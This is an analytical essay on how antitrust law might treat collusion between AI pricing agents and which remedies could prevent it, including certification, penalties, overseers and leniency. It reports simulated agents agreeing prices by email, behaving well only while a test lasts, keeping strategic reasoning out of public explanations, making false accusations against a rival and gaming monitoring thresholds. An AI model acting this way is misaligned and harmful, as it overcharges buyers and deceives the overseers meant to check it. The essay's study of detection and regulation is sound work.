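Suppose firm A's AI agent emails firm B's agent to propose that both firms charge $3 from Monday, and B's agent accepts. AI agents have made such agreements in simulated vending-machine businesses. The emails would be better evidence than prosecutors have against most human cartels, because they contain both the offer and the acceptance.

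If the managers had asked for the pact, this would be a messenger case. They would also be in serious legal trouble if they had read the emails and let the arrangement continue. If nobody at either firm knew, an American court would have to decide whether software can bind a firm to an agreement as an employee can. In 2018, Harrington doubted that a court would find an agreement between programs, but he was writing about pricing software that exchanged no messages.

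It wouldn't help B if its agent had accepted and then charged $2.99. Harrington considers a similar case, in which two firms promise each other to raise prices but only one does. He argues that there was no real meeting of minds, but that exchanging such promises should still be illegal per se because they hardly ever do any good. By that reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent defection from the pact it had proposed would be no defence for a real operator.

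Suppose instead that B's agent never replied but began charging $3 on Monday. Under *Eturas*, a firm that knew about the message would have to show that it hadn't gone along with it. It is unclear whether a firm legally counts as knowing about a message that only its software has read. If it doesn't, managers have an incentive not to check their software's messages.

### Two language models say nothing

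Now suppose the two agents can't exchange messages and both settle on $3 after watching each other's prices, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Buyers pay the same extra $50 a round, but this is probably not an offence under American law. Even a note in which an agent plans to avoid a price war wouldn't change this, because Posner's firm may also keep its price high for fear of how its rivals would respond. The result would probably be the same under European law, since the firms have had no contact and there are other plausible explanations for the matching prices, such as two copies of one model reacting alike to the same data.

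Small changes to the facts could make the conduct illegal. For example, the agents might hide messages in the last digits of their prices, as Omnipoint did with its bids for radio licences, or the managers might have agreed beforehand to buy the same model because they expected it to keep prices up. The supplier might also retrain the model on both firms' confidential sales data and use it to advise each of them, which would look more like RealPage's service than Cendyn's. The CMA tells firms to take "extreme care" when discussing pricing algorithms with rivals.

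### Who answers for the agent?

Those who would hold the firm responsible compare its software to an employee. An American court ruled in 1983 that a company can be criminally liable for its employees' antitrust violations even if they acted against its express instructions. Harrington notes that companies also answer for consultants they hire to manage prices. He quotes the lawyers Gosselin, Jones and Martin, who argued in 2017 that software is always the product of its programmers, who can make it comply with the Sherman Act. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission also considers an algorithm to be under the firm's control, like an employee, so a firm can't escape liability by saying that the algorithm chose the price.

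Harrington objects that a program, unlike an employee, may not be able to take part in a meeting of minds. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules. People outside think he understands them, but he doesn't, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Even if a program understood what it was doing, an agreement would also require each program to understand what the other had in mind. Harrington thinks courts are unlikely to accept that programs can do this.

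Courts require little evidence of intent in price-fixing cases. Ezrachi and Stucke explain that American prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement, but not that it meant to harm anyone. A language model may record that it is joining an agreement, as Claude Fable 5 did in simulation. A prosecutor could use such a record much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission used internal emails against the trading firm Athena, whose staff had named their market-manipulating algorithm "Gravy" and boasted of "owning the game". Unlike those emails, which showed what Athena's staff knew, an agent's notes show what a manager knew only if the manager read them.

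Treating software as an employee would also solve only part of the problem. An employer is responsible for an employee's offence, so firms would be liable for the emailed pact. But a human pricing manager who watches a rival and keeps the price at $3 without any contact commits no offence, so the same conduct by software would remain legal. To prohibit it, lawmakers would have to ban something other than agreement, as Harrington proposes.

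The opposite worry is that courts will punish firms for innocently using a common tool. A hotel that buys the best forecasting software knows its rivals will probably buy it too, and Ezrachi and Stucke note that refusing the most advanced algorithm may be irrational. If shared software and higher prices were enough for liability, the hotel could avoid the risk only by using worse software. Prices might also have risen because the software correctly predicted a busy season.

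One way to limit this risk is to ask what the firm knew or should have known. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a contractor had used one company's draft bid for a Latvian public tender to prepare bids for two others. The EU Court of Justice held that a firm that didn't control its contractor was liable only if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. This standard would protect a hotel that had no reason to suspect its supplier of sharing data. It would give less protection to a firm that told an outside company's AI agent only to make money and let it email competitors, now that tests have shown such agents forming cartels.

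The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. How much legal protection this gives a firm depends on how a court classifies the agent. If the agent counted as an outside contractor, the instruction would help show that the firm hadn't accepted the risk of collusion. If it counted as an employee, an American court could hold the firm liable even though the agent disobeyed the instruction.

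## Which rules could keep competition between AI agents fair?

Laws against price fixing mostly require an agreement, and two programs that settle on a price of $3 without exchanging messages probably haven't made one. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed rules to cover such cases. Some would apply before a firm may use a program, some would change the market or the agent's instructions, and others would take effect after someone detects collusion.

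### A ban on certain pricing programs

Harrington would ban pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, whether or not anyone has made an agreement. His reason is that nobody can see how a manager plans to respond to rivals, but investigators could learn how a program responds by reading its code, or by feeding it different market conditions and recording its prices.

In the market with prices of $3 and $2.50, the ban could cover any program whose price depends on what its rival charged before. Neither seller could then punish an undercut, and both would charge $2.50. Harrington doesn't recommend such a broad ban for real markets, where a rival's price helps a firm estimate its own demand. A more likely candidate for a ban is price matching, in which a program copies a rival's price or price change. Cartels have often matched prices, whereas a competing firm might respond to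 a rival's 10 per cent increase by raising its own price 5 per cent.

To find other candidates, he suggests running learning programs in simulated markets and looking for properties that are common when prices end up high and rare when they end up competitive. Researchers would then forbid those properties and run the simulations again to see whether prices fell. A useful measure is the likelihood ratio:

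share of collusive programs that the ban covers / share of competitive programs that the ban covers.

Suppose a ban covers 60 per cent of collusive programs and 5 per cent of competitive ones, so a collusive program is 12 times as likely to be banned as a competitive one. If only one program in ten colludes, then out of 1,000 programs, the ban covers 60 of the 100 collusive ones and 45 of the 900 competitive ones. More than two in five of the banned programs would still be innocent.

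A ban on matching a rival's price changes exactly would also be easy to avoid, because a program that copied 95 per cent of each change would discourage undercutting almost as well. A stricter ban would stop a shop's software from meeting a competitor's lower price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when firms are competing, so a ban aimed only at collusion would miss some of the harm.

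Harrington admits that reading the code reveals little about programs based on deep learning, and that a program may have changed since it came under suspicion. Language models add another difficulty because one sentence in their instructions can change the prices they set. So a ban would have to cover particular combinations of model and instructions, and someone would have to test them.

### Certification before use

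*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents that reason step by step to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. It argues that neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning reliably shows whether the agent will collude.

The evidence comes from two copies of a small DeepSeek model competing in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47. When told to maximise profit, the copies charged 1.67 on average. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity as it wrote. One alteration lowered the average price to 1.49, and the opposite alteration raised the profit-gain index to 0.78. But a language model that read the agents' reasoning rated the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. Six other models were no better at telling the two cases apart.

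The proposed test would measure the prices and profits that AI agents produce. Its designers would keep the test private and replace it often, so that nobody could train a model to pass it. Each agent would face copies of itself, agents known to collude and agents known to compete. The certificate for passing would apply to one fixed set of instructions and lapse if the firm retrained the model or added instructions.

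The test would also require prices near the competitive level, because profits can fall even as prices rise. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, the profit-gain index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but the average price rose to 1.90. A test based only on profit would have counted this as an improvement.

Critics could object that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than managers, who may legally watch a rival and follow its prices. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain. This leaves out Turner's reason, that a court would have no sensible order to give. But certification partly solves that problem too, since a regulator can more easily order a firm to use a different program than order a manager to stop noticing a rival's prices.

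An agent might recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, and this worry is harder to answer. The paper suggests reading the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test, and then altering that activity, but doesn't show that this works for pricing. Also, if a certificate lapsed with every change of instructions, a shop that changes them each season would need a new certificate each time. A broader certificate would need renewing less often, but the paper's results show how easily someone could alter a model after it had passed.

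### Changing the market instead of the program

The owner of an online marketplace can encourage sellers to undercut each other without inspecting their software. *Platform design when sellers use pricing algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that reward sellers for cutting prices, for example by showing their products to more buyers.

Suppose the platform sends all 100 buyers to the seller that first drops to $2.50, for as long as it keeps that price, even if its rival matches it. The seller that undercuts can then earn $150 a round indefinitely, instead of $100, so no threat of a price war can deter it. A temporary reward is less effective, because if it lasted n rounds, a patient seller would still keep to $3 whenever δⁿ was at least 2/3. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the reward would have to last more than four years to make undercutting worthwhile.

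Under a permanent reward, the other seller earns nothing and may leave, and the remaining seller would then have no competitor. The platform may not want the rule. With a 10 per cent commission, it collects $30 a round when both sellers charge $3, but $25 when the price is $2.50, so it would gain from the rule only if lower prices attracted enough extra buyers.

Regulators could also limit how often sellers change their prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) proposes regulating when and how firms set prices, because a single firm with faster software can raise prices throughout a market without colluding. For instance, a regulator could let every seller change its price once a day at the same hour, so that none has a speed advantage.

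Limiting sellers to one price change a day would probably stop Q-learning programs from colluding. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, these programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years at one round a day. Language models would be less affected, because those tested by Fish and colleagues reached high prices within 300 rounds, or less than a year. A day's delay also wouldn't make sellers impatient enough to compete.

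The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, opposes limits and bans on pricing algorithms. It argues that these tools improve the allocation of goods and can intensify competition, and that critics blame them for problems that the surrounding market causes. The allocation argument is convincing for goods that spoil. A bakery that could change its prices only in the morning couldn't mark down unsold bread in the evening. Limiting only price increases would avoid this problem, but a seller that couldn't quickly undo a price cut might be reluctant to make one.

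### Published rules with automatic penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with rules that a program enforced. Two firms run by language models chose how much to produce of two products, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. In such a market, firms can collude by each leaving one product mostly to the other. The researchers rated collusion by how much the firms specialised, and how much one firm dominated a product, compared with what would be expected under competition.

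They used three models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, alone and in pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules.

| | No rules | Written ban | Published rules with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

A public file listed the conduct that triggered a penalty, the size of the penalty, and how a firm could return to good standing. One program compared market data with fixed thresholds, and another applied the penalties. Penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Repeat offenders could lose access to the market for a few rounds. A firm could earn credits towards lower fines by improving for two rounds. Every agent received a notice of its status each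 round.

The researchers reason that penalties deter collusion if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding.

In the market with prices of $3 and $2.50, each seller gains $25 a round by colluding. A fine of 35 per cent of a seller's $100 profit is enough to deter collusion only if the chance of being fined is at least 71 per cent. If the fine takes the whole $100, a 25 per cent chance is enough.

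The reduction in severe collusion was large, and it occurred with every model and pair. But the threat alone was seldom enough, as the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The program also looked for specialisation and dominance, the same features the researchers used to score collusion. Two firms that equally restricted their output of both products would have raised prices without raising that score. Total profit fell by 16 per cent, which suggests that competition increased, although the fines may account for some of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

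### Warnings, overseers and a third seller

Written instructions take almost no effort to add, but their effects vary by model. In the same study, the written ban reduced the average severity of collusion between two copies of xAI's Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4. Between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, it increased the average severity from 2.93 to 3.60.

The instruction to avoid collusion raised the small DeepSeek model's prices, and adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised them further, to an average of 2.07, above the monopoly price of 1.92. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* attributes this to the model becoming less rational as its instructions got longer, and reports that similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4. All these tests concern tacit collusion, where an agent has to work out which prices the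 ban covers. An instruction not to discuss prices with competitors should be easier to follow and to check.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compared a warning with two stronger remedies, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market from Fish and colleagues' experiments. The warning told agents that someone was monitoring the market. One of the stronger remedies deducted expected damages from the agents' profit, and the other added a seller that chose its prices at random around 1.47. The table gives the average price of the two LLM sellers under each of Fish and colleagues' instructions.

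| Remedy | Told not to undermine profitability | Told to consider aggressive pricing | Competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The third seller had the largest effect, although it didn't try to undercut anyone. But a regulator can't simply add one to a real market, because somebody has to stock the goods and bear the losses. Prices below the competitive level could also drive out the original sellers. The ranking is tentative because it comes from a single model and only seven runs for each combination.

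Another approach is to check each price before it takes effect. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested three versions of this with two sellers. The overseer either logged the agent's decisions, asked it once to revise the price, or vetoed the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and the revision request pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three.

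The agents' notes suggest that they understood the overseer's price cap differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a hard limit and stayed just under it, DeepSeek treated it as a target to exceed, and Claude treated it as something it had discovered about the market. Some agents also recorded strategic reasoning in private notes but left it out of their public explanations, which Anto and Vazquez call cosmetic compliance. A standard form in which agents disclosed their own conduct was more informative than the explanations or the notes, but still not reliable.

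An overseer that works with one model may fail when a firm switches to another. A veto also requires someone to work out which prices are too high.

### Making penalties work

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* bases its expected damages on an earlier model by Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price a cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same however large the overcharge. Damages grow with the overcharge, so they give the cartel a reason to charge less. In the experiment, the amount deducted from a seller's profit was its accumulated overcharge multiplied by the chance of detection, which rose with the average price. The agents weren't told the formula and saw only that high prices had become less profitable. A regulator using this rule would have to estimate the overcharge.

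Small fines may do very little to deter collusion. In the study that proposes certification, another copy of the model acted as a warden and imposed fines worth a few per cent of profit, but the profit-gain index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39.

It can also be hard to decide whom to penalize, which Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem. Investigators can trace a human cartel to the people who made the decisions, but they can hardly trace an AI agent's high price to particular numbers inside its model or episodes in its training. The developer, the firm that wrote the agent's instructions and the rival the agent was responding to may all have contributed.

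Penalising the firm that earned the profit is simpler, but Idowu and colleagues warn that it may be unfair if the firm didn't program the behaviour. Intent matters more for punishment than for compensation. A firm that overcharged buyers by accident has little reason to object to returning the money, but it has a stronger case against an additional fine.

Sanctions against an agent are easy to escape, because anyone can copy it. If a marketplace bans Model A, its developer can return with Model A.1, which differs by 1 per cent and has no record of misconduct. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. A marketplace could attach the record to the registered firm instead, and require a deposit so that opening a new account costs money.

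### Rewards for confession

Regulators often break up human cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. When the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving similar immunity to the first agent that leaves a collusive arrangement and hands over its records.

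They also describe a proposal by Banerjee that rewards defection without requiring a confession. If a seller cuts its price and its rivals retaliate, the authority makes up the lost revenue. In the two-seller market, a seller that undercuts earns $150 once and then $75 a round in the price war. If the authority adds $25 a round, the seller earns $100 in every later round, the same as under the pact, so undercutting leaves it $50 better off however patient it is. Each seller knows the other has this incentive, so neither can rely on the pact, and in theory the authority never has to pay.

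The authority would have to distinguish retaliation from competition, but in this market an agent doing either would charge $2.50. If the authority couldn't tell them apart, it might subsidise a healthy market indefinitely. Agents could also take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the rewards.

Idowu and colleagues also propose whistleblower agents, some competing in the market and others only watching it, that would earn a bounty when an overseer confirmed their reports. But an agent can learn to make false accusations, and checking them may be expensive. In the vending-machine games, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the management to fine a rival that had only matched its price cut. A careless overseer would have paid Sol a bounty for trying to suppress competition. An agent must also recognise what it has done before it can confess, and a program that has learned by trial and error to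 keep prices high may have no concept of collusion.

### A sample rule for games and tests

The organiser of a game or test can demand more than a market regulator can, because entrants choose to take part. A useful rule sets out who it covers, what they must or must not do, and what happens if they disobey, much like the rules in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment. The invented example below is for an online trading game that is open to people and AI agents and awards a prize to the richest player.

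- **Disclosure:** Before play, each entrant must state whether a person, a program or both will choose its moves.
- **Tools:** During play, entrants may use only the tools on the published list, and may affect the game only through the moves it offers.
- **Agreements:** Entrants may trade with each other but may not agree on minimum prices or share the prize.
- **Referee:** An independent referee may inspect every entrant's records. Any breach forfeits the game, even if the entrant didn't know that it was breaking a rule. Whoever registered the entrant is responsible for it.

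This would settle some of the disputes about AI systems in games. A program that won by altering the game's files would forfeit, and nobody would have to prove what it had intended. People would know when they were facing a machine, which matters in a game that allows bluffing. Complaints would also reach someone who could act on them, which didn't happen in the vending-machine games.

The rule fails in less obvious cases. A list of tools doesn't cover what a model learned in training, so a program that had memorized a chess engine's moves could play them without consulting the engine. The disclosure "both" doesn't distinguish a person who asks a program for advice once from a person who only presses the keys for it. Requiring forfeiture regardless of fault protects the result, but it could disqualify a player who set off a software bug by accident.

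The clause on agreements has the largest gap. Ten friends could each enter a copy of the same agent, and the copies might avoid undercutting each other without exchanging a message. The organiser could forbid any conduct that benefits another entrant, but this would ban the game itself, because every voluntary trade benefits both sides. Or she could let the referee void any result that defeats the purpose of the game, as the umpire did in Louisville's 1887 baseball game. That would cover the copies, but players wouldn't always know in advance what was allowed.

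### When a rule forbids too much

The same difficulty arises in markets. Suppose ten pairs of sellers like the one in the example each save $10 a round by sharing a delivery van, and one pair also fixes its price at $3. If a ban on all contact between competitors ended the pact, it would save that pair's buyers $50 a round but add $100 to the ten pairs' delivery costs. The buyers' gain exceeds the extra delivery cost only if more than one pair in five would otherwise collude. Even then, the $50 only moves from sellers to buyers, while the $10 is wasted.

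A ban on every agreement between agents would also have prevented the truces in Anthropic's experiment, where agents rewriting the same program stopped sabotaging each other. A narrower ban on agreements about prices would have allowed those truces, but it wouldn't have protected the users whose agents gave up their tasks. Idowu and colleagues add that one safeguard can weaken another, since an agent that can't communicate with others may also be unable to report a cartel.
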